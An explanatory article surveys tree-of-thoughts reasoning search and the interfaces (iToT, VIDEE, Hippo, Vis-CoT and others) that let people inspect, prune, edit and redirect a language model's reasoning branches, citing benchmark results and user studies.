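# How people steer a language model's reasoning search: inspecting, pruning and redirecting its branches

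## What is a reasoning search, and where can a person enter it?

In a reasoning search, a program has a language model write several alternative next steps toward solving a problem, compares them, and continues only from those that look best. The alternatives form a tree, with the problem at the root and finished answers at the tips. The whole search can run out of the user's sight, but some interfaces show the tree and let the user choose a branch, delete one, edit a step or add a new one before the answer is final. Steering is any such action the user takes to try to change the reasoning that follows.

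### How a model writes, and why the next attempt differs

A language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Other software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and feeds the longer text back in. The text that goes in at each round is the context: the question plus everything the model has written so far. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product,

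p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

in which each factor looks only backwards. Nothing in the procedure returns to an earlier token to change it.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token; at higher values, it picks less likely ones more often. Two runs on the same question can differ at the first word, and every later word then depends on that one. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) shows that an opening word such as "Let" or "To" was enough to change the structure, length and accuracy of a model's reasoning on identical questions.

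A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. It helps because each step goes into the context, where later steps can build on it, but bad steps go in too. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave number puzzles to GPT-4, then the leading model. About 60% of its chains of thought had already failed after the first step, or roughly the first three words.

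One simple remedy is self-consistency, which samples many chains for the same question and returns the most common answer. This majority vote needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Best-of-N sampling instead uses a scorer to rate N finished chains and returns the top one. In both methods every chain starts from scratch, so it can't build on a good beginning in another chain.

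*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) gives a toy case in which a solution takes ten steps and each step has an even chance of going right or reaching a dead end. A single chain of reasoning succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. If a person or a program can recognise each dead end, the search can go back to the last good step and try again, which takes two tries per step on average, or about 20 in all.

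### The tree-of-thoughts loop

Yao and colleagues gave that job to the model and wrapped a search program around it. In their method, a thought is one step of the search, and a state is the problem together with the thoughts so far. The older phrase "intermediate reasoning step" can mean either, so *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) drops it. A branch is a thought with everything that follows from it. The designer chooses the size of a thought, which has to be small enough for the model to produce several different candidates and big enough for the model to judge whether a candidate helps. For example, a thought could be an equation in a number puzzle, a word in a crossword, or a short plan for an essay.

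The program then repeats four operations:

1. Propose. From each current state, the model writes k candidate thoughts. The program can sample the same prompt k times, which suits long and open-ended thoughts, or ask for a list in one go, which avoids duplicates when thoughts are short.
2. Score. A separate prompt asks the model to rate each new state, for instance as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". Where a rating makes little sense, as with the coherence of an essay, the model compares the candidates and votes for one.
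3. Select. The program keeps the b best states and prunes the rest.
4. Extend or backtrack. The program goes on from the survivors, or returns to an earlier state and tries another way.

Keeping the b best states at every level is breadth-first search. Depth-first search follows the most promising thought downwards until it reaches an answer or the score drops below a threshold, then backs up to the parent state and takes the next candidate. Later systems often use Monte Carlo tree search, which came out of game-playing programs. As Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe it, the program plays branches out to the end, records how well they did, and at each state s picks the step a with the highest value of

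Q(s,a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s,a) ).

Q is the estimated reward of the step, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s,a) is the number of times the program has taken that step from it. The second term is large for steps that the program has rarely tried, so the constant c sets how strongly the search favors them.

In the Game of 24, one of Yao and colleagues' test tasks, the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, using each number once. Each thought is an equation that replaces two numbers with one, so a solution has three thoughts. In the example below, the numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes five first equations, and the program keeps three. The ratings are invented.

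| First thought | Numbers left | Model's rating | Can it reach 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | maybe | yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | maybe | no |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | impossible | yes, (19 − 13) × 4 |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible | no |

The program keeps the top three rows and so makes two mistakes. It will keep searching from 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24, and it has discarded 4, 13 and 19, which can. A rater that goes by size could easily make the second mistake, because 13 and 19 already add up to more than 24. Yao and colleagues' scoring prompt encouraged such "too big/small" judgements, alongside a few quick trial calculations.

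In the next round the model proposes 10 − 4 = 6 from the first row, leaving 4 and 6, and in the last round it proposes 4 × 6 = 24. The answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The search succeeded despite wrongly pruning a good state because two other good states survived. If the puzzle had only one path to a solution, the same mistake would have made the search fail, since breadth-first search never returns to a pruned state.

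### The original results

Yao and colleagues ran the method on 100 fairly hard games, keeping five states per level (b = 5) and rating each thought three times. GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly, 4.0% with a chain of thought and 9.0% with a majority vote over 100 chains. The tree search solved 74%, or 45% when the program kept only one state per level. The search generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, against 6,700 for 100 separate chains, so the amount of text does not explain the gap. Even a perfect judge picking the best of those 100 chains would have solved only 49%. The search cost more per puzzle, $0.74 against $0.47.

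On 20 small crosswords, depth-first search got 60% of the words right and solved four puzzles outright, while chain of thought got under 16% of the words right. Wrongful pruning was a problem. For example, GPT-4 mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling of "agenda", and the program could abandon a correct grid because of such an error. When the researchers switched pruning off, the results got worse overall, but the search found correct solutions to three puzzles that the pruning version could not solve within its limit of 100 steps.

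GPT-4 did badly on these tasks without help. The tree added little on tasks where the model already did well, raising the score from 86% to 90% on a sample of school arithmetic problems and from 82% to 83% on questions that mostly test general knowledge. The 74% result comes from one puzzle and one model from 2023.

### How things stand in 2026

The main change since then is that much of the trial and error now happens inside the model. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it tries an approach, checks it, drops it and starts again. *A Fragile Number Sense* (2025) tested three such models on the Game of 24. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76% of the puzzles, o3 54% and DeepSeek R1 47%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 74% because the puzzles differed from the 2023 set. Newer models have since replaced all three.

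Backtracking of this sort can be a good or a bad sign. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) marked every reversal in 6,000 reasoning traces that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote on competition mathematics. A single early correction often accompanied a right answer. In traces with wrong answers, the reversals were more often serious, and they kept recurring and clustered towards the end.

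When a model reverses course inside a trace, a person who wants to steer it gets only more text. The abandoned attempt stays in the context, and the model has not scored its steps or stored alternatives to them. Software can later draw a tree from the trace, but its branches are parts of one linear text, whereas each branch in a real search is a separate state from which the program can restart the model.

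Some current products still explore real alternatives. In Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) credits the mode's results to parallel reasoning that explores several hypotheses at once. Providers often keep such parallel attempts hidden and give the user one answer. Some agent systems also still run the full cycle of proposing, ranking and refining. Google DeepMind (2026) describes one for scientific research in which a ranking agent runs an "idea tournament" of pairwise comparisons, other agents rework the winners, and a scientist reviews the final proposal.

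Whether an explicit tree is worth the extra computation is less clear than it looked in 2023. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) compared several tree searches with best-of-N on 23 mathematics benchmarks. A separately trained scorer rated the steps. Best-of-N with eight chains averaged 72.7% and the best tree search 71.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant, but the trees generated far more tokens. The researchers attribute this result to the scorer, whose ratings were least informative early in a solution, where a tree search has to rely on them.

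More computation does not always help either. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard Monte Carlo search's accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 56.7% to 53.6% when its budget rose from roughly 7,000 to 17,000 tokens. The search kept returning to a few steps and neglected the others. Accuracy reached 58.4% with a different selection rule, which spreads the budget evenly over the candidates, drops the worse half and repeats. On the Game of 24, the search with this rule reached 85.3%, compared with 54.1% for best-of-N, but used about twice as many tokens.

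Pruning can make a search fail in a way that a larger token budget may not fix. Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, tested a search that merges branches whose steps it rates as similar in meaning and permanently discards the branches it merges into others. With the smaller of two Llama models, this search ran out of states to extend on 1,308 of 1,319 arithmetic problems, and raising the budget from 3,000 to 10,000 tokens changed almost nothing. A Monte Carlo search in the same study ran out of tokens instead. With the larger model and a 3,000-token budget, it failed to finish even one candidate answer on 74% of a harder problem set, because it needs many trials before its estimates are reliable.

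Separate branches can repeat the same reasoning. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) argues that this is one reason a tree structure alone doesn't guarantee a large gain. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) found similar repetition in creative writing. Of eight responses from ordinary tree-of-thoughts branching at a medium temperature, only 2.3 on average were distinct in substance.

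Azarmehr and colleagues give a reason to think wide trees are often unnecessary. They prove that if the program had the true average number of further steps needed from each state, the best strategy would be to keep the best state so far, draw one continuation, move there if it is better, and otherwise draw again. A version that uses estimates of these values solved 81% of Game of 24 puzzles, counting the better of two runs, compared with 74% for the original method, and used about a fifth fewer tokens. But the proof depends on accurate values, and the researchers also show that even small errors in the worst places can make the strategy very inefficient, so a wide tree offers some protection when the values are wrong.

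This fits with *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which finds tree search most effective where a program can reliably check results, such as numerical answers or code with tests. The Game of 24 is nearly ideal for this. The negative findings are also limited, because Cinquin, Ugadiarov, Mahila and their colleagues all worked with models of three to eight billion parameters, which are tiny by 2026 standards.

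### Where a person can step in

In an explicit search, proposing, scoring, selecting and stopping are separate operations, so a person can take over one and leave the others to the machine.

A person who takes over proposing writes a thought, and the model continues from it. In the example above, the user might type 9 + 10 = 19 when the model has missed it. Bamberger and colleagues automate a version of this with software that starts the model's next step with a chosen opening, such as "For example", which the model then has to continue. On the creative-writing test this doubled the number of distinct responses, to 4.6 out of eight. One of Yao and colleagues' side experiments suggests that, for this puzzle, good proposals were harder to get than good ratings. When GPT-4 proposed the equations and the weaker GPT-3.5 rated them, the pair solved 64% of the puzzles. With the roles reversed, they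 solved 31%.

Overruling a score is a smaller intervention. The user changes "impossible" to "maybe" on the state 4, 13, 19, and the selection rule then applies the new rating. How far to trust the model's own ratings is a large question, but scoring could clearly be better. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiments, at least one of the eight chains was right 79.8% of the time, while the chain the scorer picked was right seven percentage points less often.

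Selecting means deciding which states the search continues from, regardless of their scores. The user can prune a branch, keep one that the program would drop, or bring back a dropped one if the software has stored it. In breadth-first search, the user compares a whole level of rival states, while in depth-first search the user sees one path at a time and decides when to abandon it.

When the search is ending, the user can choose which answer to submit. They can also accept an answer early, or make the program keep searching when it is about to finish. In the crossword experiment, the program submitted the deepest grid it had reached and solved four puzzles. It would have solved seven if it had submitted the best grid in its search tree. Identifying the best grid each time assumes a judge who knows the solutions, so seven is the most a person could have solved by choosing which grid to submit.

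Intervening in a tree search differs from sending a follow-up prompt. If a user in an ordinary chat writes "try 9 + 10 first", the software adds that sentence to the context after the earlier attempt, and the model writes one new continuation. The model can still draw on the earlier attempt and doesn't have to start from the suggested step. In a tree search, the program builds a new context from the branch the user chose and leaves out the deleted branches. Yao and colleagues' program for the Game of 24 went further and passed on only the remaining numbers, so a model that received 4, 13 and 19 had to work with those. The other branches stay in storage so the user can return to them.

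When software draws a tree from a single reasoning trace, deleting a box changes only the drawing, unless the software also cuts the corresponding text from the context and has the model write again from that point.

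## How does a person steer a tree of model-generated steps?

The original tree-of-thoughts program ran from the puzzle to the answer on its own. It did not show the user the tree, and anyone who wanted to apply it to a new kind of task had to write code. *iToT* (interactive tree of thoughts), built at ETH Zurich by Boyle, Gupta and colleagues (2024), adds a web interface to the same search and is the clearest example of a real search that a user can inspect and steer. The user describes a task in ordinary language, reads the thoughts the model proposes and the model's ranking of them, and chooses which one the model continues from.

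### Earlier branching interfaces

Several earlier tools also showed people alternatives that a language model could have written, but these were words, passages or whole answers, and the model did not rate them as steps towards a solution.

*Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes a tool for fiction writers, now known as Loom, that uses GPT-3 to generate several continuations of a passage, keeps them all and lets the writer go on from any of them. One view shows the whole tree of storylines, and another shows a single path as normal text. The software's page, *loom* by socketteer, also lists commands for editing a passage in place and rearranging the tree.

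Reynolds and McDonell tried their prototypes with five users. The users became passive when continuations were easy to generate but harder to edit, and relied almost entirely on what GPT-3 had written. Reynolds and McDonell also suggest branching where the model spreads probability over several tokens, because at some points in a text it gives one token a probability above 99%, and forcing an alternative there produces nonsense.

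*generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024) lets the user steer the search at the level of single tokens. It displays the tree from beam search, a breadth-first search in which each step is a token and the score is its probability. The user can edit a token, remove it and everything after it, or have the model continue from any point. In one demonstration, the most probable branch gets stuck repeating "a nation of immigrants, of immigrants, of immigrants", and the user avoids the repetition by picking the second most probable branch.

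Six people without a linguistics background tried this tool with GPT-2, a small and already old model. They found the alternative paths helpful for coming up with ideas but disliked the manual work. Some suggested making each node a whole sentence. One felt that the model was "working against him" when he tried to steer it.

Token probabilities are also hard to read as a sign of quality. For *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023), the researchers first watched five people check facts in a model's answers. Four of them looked at token probabilities and agreed that they were not enough, because a low value may only mean that the model could have worded the same thing differently, for instance "football player" for "footballer". People also struggled to compare more than about three answers. RELIC therefore compares answers for them by splitting the main answer into single claims, looking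 for the same information in other answers to the same prompt, and showing how many agree. The answers are independent, as in self-consistency, so there is no search tree to steer.

Furui Cheng and Mennatallah El-Assady worked on RELIC and later on iToT. El-Assady had also worked on generAItor. Each node in iToT is a full thought, and the model evaluates how good it is.

### Setting up a tree in iToT

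The user starts with up to three prompts. The main prompt describes the task, as in any chatbot. The example prompt shows a good sequence of steps for a similar task, and the evaluation prompt gives the criteria the model should use to judge its own thoughts. iToT inserts the example and evaluation prompts into fixed instructions for the tree-of-thoughts procedure, and uses default versions of these two prompts if the user leaves them blank.

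Some settings stay fixed once the tree exists, such as the temperature and whether the model evaluates thoughts one at a time or by comparing them. The user can change others at any point, including how many thoughts the model generates for the next layer and how many of them appear on screen.

Each layer has two to five thoughts, shown with the model's ranking. The tree grows only when the user clicks on a thought. The model then writes possible continuations of the path that leads to it, and the user can click on one of those in turn. If every thought had five children, the tree would contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 thoughts after three layers, but a user who expands one thought per layer has only 15 to read.

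Green marks the path that the model has rated most promising, and yellow marks the path that the user expanded most recently. Where the two paths diverge, the user has chosen a different branch from the one the model rated highest.

Once a thought has children, its "generate" button hides or shows them. Hidden thoughts remain in the search, but in practice a collapsed branch in iToT behaves much like a pruned one, since neither will grow unless the user returns to it. Boyle and colleagues describe no command for deleting or rewriting one of the model's thoughts. A user who dislikes a thought can leave it alone or correct it by adding a better one to the same layer.

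To add a step, the user clicks a plus sign next to any layer and types a thought, and the model immediately writes thoughts that could follow it. Boyle and colleagues intended this for steps the model missed and for ideas too unusual for it to propose.

The user takes over selection in the search loop and can also propose thoughts alongside the model. The model's ranking is mostly advice, but it can affect what the user sees when iToT generates more thoughts than it displays. The "greedy" setting displays the highest-ranked thoughts, so the user may never see a good step that the model ranks low. The alternative is to choose the displayed thoughts at random.

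### Grouping thoughts that mean the same

Boyle and colleagues noticed that thoughts in the same layer often repeated one idea, mainly in tasks with few possible answers. In one case the model generated "RILLE" and "Rille" as separate thoughts. iToT stacks such duplicates in one place on the screen, and the user can open the stack to read them all.

iToT lets the user choose between two ways of detecting duplicate thoughts. In the first, a small language model turns each thought into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and iToT groups thoughts whose embeddings are close enough. The second uses a model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another, and counts two thoughts as duplicates if each follows from the other. RELIC groups answers with the same test. The choice can matter because two sentences that differ only by the word "not"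 may have similar embeddings even though they contradict each other. The user can also set the threshold for grouping.

A stack also gives the user some information about the model. If none of the proposed answers to a factual question group together, the model is varying where there should be one answer, which Boyle and colleagues treat as a warning sign. For a story or a holiday plan, the user wants this variety. A large stack is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems, because a model can repeat a mistake just as easily.

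### The graph proof

In the most informative of iToT's three case studies, a student has a graph theory exercise, which is to prove that if a graph G is not connected, its complement is connected. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, and edges that join some pairs of them. It is connected if there is a path along the edges between every two vertices. The complement of G has the same vertices, but its edges join exactly the pairs that are not joined in G.

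Suppose G has four vertices, A, B, C and D, and only two edges, A–B and C–D, so it has two separate parts. The complement has the edges A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. A and C, which had no path between them in G, now have a direct edge. A and B have lost their edge but are still connected through C.

A full proof has to deal with both kinds of pair. Call the two vertices u and v.

1. If u and v are in different parts of G, then G has no edge between them, so the complement does.
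2. If u and v are in the same part, pick a vertex w in another part, which must exist because G is not connected. G has no edge from w to u or to v, so the complement has both edges, and u–w–v is a path.

The student had first tried to prove the statement by taking two vertices with no path between them in G and showing that the complement connects them. This covers the first case but not the second. When the student turned to iToT, the model offered two opening steps and ranked the one that used this same approach higher. The student recognized the approach and chose the other step.

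The top-ranked step, which Boyle and colleagues call wrong, is strictly speaking incomplete. Someone who remembered the second case could still build a proof on it. But the step covers only vertices with no path between them, so the later steps can lead to a conclusion that seems complete but leaves out pairs that G already connects. The other step is about the graph as a whole. Starting the proof from the separate parts of G makes it easier to see that two vertices may lie in the same part or in different ones.

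Even with the better opening, the student was not sure that the proof the model finished in the third step covered the case of two vertices in the same part. The student added a thought saying that this case still had to be shown, and the model then wrote out the argument.

A user of an ordinary chatbot could have asked for the missing case in a follow-up message. The tree helped more at the start, when it showed the student a second approach next to the model's top-ranked one. A search that kept only the top-ranked thought would have dropped the approach that worked. The student could choose that approach without knowing the proof, by recognizing that the other one had already failed. A student who had not tried the exercise beforehand would have had less reason to overrule the ranking.

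### Changing the plan and the criteria

In another case study, a user plans a three-day trip to Barcelona and gives an earlier weekend in Frankfurt as the example. The user accepts the model's top suggestion for the first day but already has plans for the second, and types them in as an added thought. The model then proposes activities for the third day that fit around those plans. Here the user adds information the model lacked, rather than correcting an error, and can do so without restarting the plan.

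In the remaining case study, again on the graph proof, a researcher wanted the model to rank the two opening steps correctly. Under the original evaluation prompt, the model judged whether a thought was coherent with the earlier ones and helped to solve the problem. The researcher first replaced this prompt with an instruction to value steps that "use more of the graph", but the model still ranked the wrong step first. When the researcher changed the instruction to value "a global approach as opposed to a local one", the model picked the right step.

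This shows that a small change in wording can reverse a ranking. The reversal is weak evidence that the new criterion is better, because the researcher already knew the right answer and changed the instruction until the model's ranking matched it. Boyle and colleagues do not report trying the successful wording on other proofs, and some proofs need to start from individual vertices.

### What the iToT demonstrations leave open

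Boyle and colleagues wrote all three case studies to demonstrate their own system. They did not run a controlled user study, so there is no measure of how often people choose better steps than the model or make things worse. The available models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. A current reasoning model would probably not need help with a textbook exercise like the graph proof.

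The researchers also report that output quality depended heavily on the example and evaluation prompts. The defaults worked well for creative tasks but worse for tasks with strict rules, such as crosswords, so users with such tasks have to write good prompts before the tree is much help. GPT-3.5 Turbo was cheaper but less reliable at keeping to the required format. There was a noticeable wait for each new layer, so the designers added a display of what the system was doing to keep users from mistaking the delay for a fault.

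The user had to expand every layer by hand because iToT had no automatic mode. The researchers list as the natural next step a mode that would follow the model's own ratings to a final answer.

### Trees that can also grow by themselves

Three systems from 2025 combine automatic search with manual control. The closest to iToT is *VIDEE* (Lee, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a tool for planning how to analyze large collections of text. Each node is a task, such as finding topics or measuring sentiment, and a path from the root to a tip is a complete plan. A Monte Carlo tree search adds two tasks at a time while the user watches. The user can let the search run or advance it step by step, and can choose which node it expands next. They can also delete or regenerate a branch, add a task, or switch to a greedy search that concentrates on the best-scoring path.

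VIDEE gives its users more influence over the scores than iToT does. Three language models rate each task from 1 to 5 on whether it is simple enough to carry out in one step, whether it follows from the previous task, and how much it matters for the goal. The program averages their ratings and combines the scores along a path with a geometric mean, which penalizes a single weak step more than an ordinary average does. For instance, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.70 but have a geometric mean of about 0.62. If the user corrects a score and explains why, the program gives that explanation to the scoring models as an example, so one correction can affect ratings elsewhere in the tree. Users can also rewrite the criteria.

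Automation makes large trees practical. Each expansion took about five seconds and cost half a cent, and a complete tree had 80 nodes on average and took up to seven minutes. Six graduate students tried the system. Most preferred to complete one good path before looking at alternatives, because a search that explored many directions at once gave them too many options. They treated the scores as suggestions and liked being able to correct them, but rarely felt the need. The two most experienced participants wanted to run the plans and compare their results.

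Lee and colleagues did not compare these students with people who had no tree to steer, so the study cannot show whether steering produced better plans. In a separate test, another language model rated VIDEE's plans higher than expert-written ones in six of ten comparisons, but VIDEE had made those plans without human intervention.

*IRIS* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar search to develop research proposals. The program can write a new proposal, or revise one using published literature, criticism from a reviewing model or feedback from the researcher. The researcher can direct these revisions or let the search run on its own. The reviewing model can also comment on particular passages, and the researcher can discard irrelevant comments before the program scores the proposal, to keep bad criticism from steering the search.

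Eight researchers used IRIS for about an hour each and rated the tree's steerability 4.2 out of 5 on average. Two found their hypothesis substantially better afterwards, four found it marginally better and two saw little difference. This study also had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from spending an hour on the idea.

The third system, *Narrative Studio* (Ghaffari and Hokamp, 2025), is for writing stories. The writer picks an event and asks the model what happens next or what could have caused it. The writer can also hand the tree to an automatic search and tell it, for example, to rate events by how interesting they are. On 20 story openings, the automatic search scored higher than a method that picked continuations at random, with another language model as the judge. The test did not include any human steering.

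Other recent tools share parts of this design without giving a person control of the search. *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) lets people compare the solutions that coding agents tried, and *Atlas* (2026) shows the paths that a research agent followed, postponed or ruled out. In *TreeFlex* (2026), the model chooses which node to continue from. The search in *VisInteract* (2026) uses a simulated user's ratings of finished charts, but that user never works on the tree. Hippo, the interface in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), lets people add, edit and delete nodes, but it builds its tree from one linear reasoning text.

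## How can one long reasoning text be turned into branches a person can edit?

To show a reasoning trace as a tree, software has to split the text into pieces and decide how they connect. It can group the pieces by topic, keep them in the order the model wrote them, or link each step to the earlier steps it relies on. Each choice gives a different tree for the same trace, so it changes what a user removes by deleting a node.

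These interfaces also need the full reasoning text, which not every provider supplies. Conklin and North (2026) report in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* that OpenAI's hosted service gives developers only summaries of the reasoning, whereas the services for Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the full text.

### Hippo: a tree of topics

Hippo, the prototype in *Interactive Reasoning*, is for decisions that depend on the user's own circumstances, such as where to travel during spring break. DeepSeek-R1 writes the trace. A second model, GPT-4o, does most of the work of turning it into a tree:

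1. Structure. The program divides the trace by topic, because one topic can run over several paragraphs, and passes it to GPT-4o in small chunks, because language models often do worse on long inputs. GPT-4o inserts tags into the original text to mark where a topic begins and where it splits into sub-topics.
2. Clarify. GPT-4o tags the passages where the user could supply something the model is guessing at, such as a preference or a personal experience.
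3. Remove duplicate questions. Before it shows a new question, the program compares the question's embedding with those of earlier ones. It drops the question if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, is above 0.8.
4. Link. GPT-4o matches the sentences of the final answer to nodes in the tree. When the user points at a sentence, Hippo highlights the matching nodes.

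In the spring break example, the trace lists Cancun, Miami and the Caribbean as beach destinations, then quieter beaches for people who dislike crowds. The quieter beaches become a sub-topic of beach destinations. The trace also includes "Wait, what is the user's budget?", which Hippo turns into a question for the user. Later the trace mentions the Caribbean twice, once as a destination and once for cruises, and the duplicate check is meant to keep Hippo from asking about both.

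The method assumes that reasoning moves from the general to the specific. This is plausible for travel advice but less so for a mathematical trace, in which the model may correct an early step much later. Hippo's tags mark topics and sub-topics, but they cannot mark one passage as a correction of another.

The boxes appear one at a time, each topic followed by all its sub-topics before the next topic begins. Hippo is following the order of the trace, which matches the order of a depth-first search, though no search is taking place. The user can pause at any point, rewrite a node, delete it alone or with everything under it, or have the model write it again. They can also add nodes by typing a prompt under an existing one. Collapsing part of the tree replaces it on the screen with a summary. When the user asks for the answer, the reasoning model writes it from the edited text.

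An early version of Hippo stopped at every node for confirmation, which demanded too much attention. The later version stops only at nodes that GPT-4o has flagged, and the user can answer or skip the question. Participants in the user study rarely edited nodes that weren't flagged. GPT-4o can also flag the wrong nodes. When a neuroscientist asked how the brain consolidates memories, Hippo stopped at "But I'm a bit fuzzy on the mechanisms of reactivation". The neuroscientist had nothing to add. The sentence was about a gap in the model's knowledge, which no preference or personal detail from the user would have filled.

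The designers first used a smaller language model to link sentences in the answer to nodes in the tree, but it often took more than a minute on long traces, so they switched to GPT-4o. Both versions link a node to a sentence if the node's meaning supports the sentence's meaning. The designers note that such a match does not show that the node caused the sentence. For instance, a sentence about cheap hotels may match a node about the budget even if the model would have recommended cheap hotels anyway.

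### Vis-CoT: a chain of steps

Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025), in *Vis-CoT*, leave out topics and make each reasoning step a node. Their prompt asks the model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, to write its reasoning in clearly separated steps. A program then turns the text into a graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of steps and E is the set of arrows between them. Each node has four attributes,

vᵢ = (sᵢ, cᵢ, σᵢ, τᵢ).

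Here s is the text of the step, and c is a confidence score based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. The state σ starts as "valid" and changes when the user intervenes. The type τ marks the step as a premise, an inference or a conclusion, and the program can estimate the type from keywords. A node's color shows its type, and its size or border can show the confidence score.

Pather and colleagues define an arrow from one step to another as a logical dependency. For an ordinary chain of thought, however, their formula simply connects each step to the next:

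E = {(v₁, v₂), (v₂, v₃), …, (vₙ₋₁, vₙ)}.

Their example shows the difference. A farmer has 15 cows and 23 chickens, sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens, and the question is how many legs are on the farm. The model's trace had nine steps, which the table below shortens to six.

| Node | Step | Previous node in the chain | What the step relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 15 − 6 = 9 cows | none | the question |
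| v₂ | 23 + 8 = 31 chickens | v₁ | the question |
| v₃ | 9 × 4 = 36 cow legs | v₂ | v₁ |
| v₄ | 31 × 2 = 62 chicken legs | v₃ | v₂ |
| v₅ | 36 + 62 = 98 legs | v₄ | v₃ and v₄ |
| v₆ | 98 + 2 = 100, with the farmer's own legs | v₅ | v₅ |

The number of chickens has nothing to do with the number of cows, yet the chain has an arrow from v₁ to v₂.

The user has three operations:

- Flagging changes a node's state from "valid" to "flagged" and marks it on the screen, for instance in red. The steps after it stay. If the user then adds a step further down, the program leaves the flagged step out of the text it sends to the model, but keeps later steps that may rely on it.
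- Pruning removes a node together with every node that the arrows lead to from it. If V_sub(vᵢ) is that set of nodes, including vᵢ itself, the remaining nodes are V \ V_sub(vᵢ).
- Adding a step, which Pather and colleagues call grafting, attaches a thought written by the user to a node vₚ. The graph gains the node v_new and the arrow (vₚ, v_new), and the model continues from there.

In the farm example, the user pruned the step that counted the farmer's legs. The chain then ended at 98, the correct answer, and the model did not have to write anything more. This case was easy because the mistake came at the end.

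Suppose instead that the model had subtracted the new chickens and written 23 − 8 = 15 at v₂. Pruning v₂ would remove everything from v₂ to v₆, including the correct number of cow legs at v₃. The user could then add 23 + 8 = 31 after v₁, but the model would have to work out the cow legs again and could make a new mistake.

The user could also add the correction without pruning. Two arrows would then lead out of node v₁, one to the original v₂ and one to the correction. Until the user adds the correction, the graph has no alternative continuations.

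### Linking steps to their premises

A graph that followed the last column of the table would let the user remove fewer nodes. Removing a wrong v₂ would also remove v₄, v₅ and v₆, but v₃ could stay because it relies only on v₁.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a tool that builds a graph of this kind. ReasonDiag splits a trace into sentences and sets aside those that make no checkable claim, such as "Let us consider this approach". For each remaining sentence, a language model identifies the premises in the preceding text. In an earlier test by other researchers, this method found 90% of the correct links, so the graph is likely to be missing some.

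ReasonDiag then checks factual claims against web sources and uses a logic solver to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. In one example, a trace dates the Hubble telescope's launch to 1992 and subtracts that year from 2025 to find how long ago it was. The subtraction follows from the premise, but the telescope was launched in 1990. A user who sees that the answer depends on the launch date can trace the error back to it. ReasonDiag only diagnoses errors, so the user cannot correct the date and have the model continue.

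Another way to get the links is to ask the reasoning model for them. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gives the model worked examples in which every piece of reasoning is tagged as a fact, question, goal, premise, partial result or final answer. A tag can also include a reference to an earlier piece, such as "#2". The user can click on a piece to highlight everything it depends on. If the model makes formatting mistakes, the program shows what it can recover or shows plain text instead. On mathematical problems, the tags did not lower the model's accuracy.

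Users of this interface can comment on a faulty step. The program then keeps the steps before it, adds the comment and has the model rewrite the rest. Here too, a correction at v₂ would discard the correct v₃, because the program cuts the text by position, even though the references displayed in the interface would show that v₃ does not depend on v₂.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed scheme for linking steps. It sorts steps into eight types, such as planning, reasoning and reflection, and uses 14 kinds of link. Some links show that one step follows from another. Others show that a step checks, contradicts or abandons an earlier one, which neither Hippo's tags nor Vis-CoT's arrows can do.

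Two people independently labeled each of 31 traces. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.89 for types and 0.92 for links. Language models labeled types well but were less accurate on links. Their best F1 scores, which count both missed and wrongly added labels, were 0.87 for types and 0.65 for links. When the researchers instead corrected 30 graphs the software had already made, the scores rose to 0.91 and 0.87. This is an easier test, because a reviewer who starts from a finished graph may accept a doubtful link they would not have drawn themselves.

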